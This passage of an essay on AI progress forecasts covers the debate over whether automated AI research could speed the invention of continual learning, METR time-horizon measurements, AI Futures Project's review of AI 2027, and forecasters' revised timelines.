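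The main disagreement is about whether AI that can't yet learn as people do could help invent AI that can. Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. A reader who defends AI 2027 replies that such a researcher only has to speed up ordinary research. If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at today's pace, the reader argues, a few years of progress would leave 5 to 15 years of work, which automation could compress into 1 to 3. Both can accept today's measurements of coding ability, because they disagree about whether automating code and experiments would speed up the search for new ideas.

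OpenAI's experience gives each side some support. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI researchers attributed most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but that some pretraining specialists said they had developed certain solutions with Codex. One said an agent had suggested important ideas.

### How earlier forecasts have done

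Slow extrapolations of the time horizon have underestimated its growth. METR's original paper put o3's horizon at about 110 minutes in spring 2025. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to 5.4 hours by March 2026, and doubling every four months to about 12 hours. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, although changes to the set of tasks make the comparison approximate.

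Forecasts of practical effects have more often been too fast. AI Futures Project estimates that reality has moved at 70 to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 instead of early that year. The project says the scenario was wrong to expect China to consolidate its AI companies by mid-2026, and that it overestimated how prominent AI would become in public opinion. Naam, a harsher critic, calculates that the original scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times longer than those agents now handle reliably in real research. The scenario's writers had warned that benchmark times and real times might differ greatly, but the 70 to 90% estimate is weak evidence about that gap if most of the measures behind it are themselves benchmarks or estimates by insiders.

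Expectations about how much AI speeds up AI research have recently been too low, if METR's report on Anthropic is right. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR estimated about 2. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. METR's estimate makes that tripling seem more likely, though it doesn't settle the question.

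Individual forecasts also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months of new evidence. Patel has changed his target instead. He says that in 2020 he would have been certain that a model like Gemini 3 could automate half of knowledge work. When it couldn't, he concluded that such work requires more than he had thought. He expects to make a similar correction by 2030.
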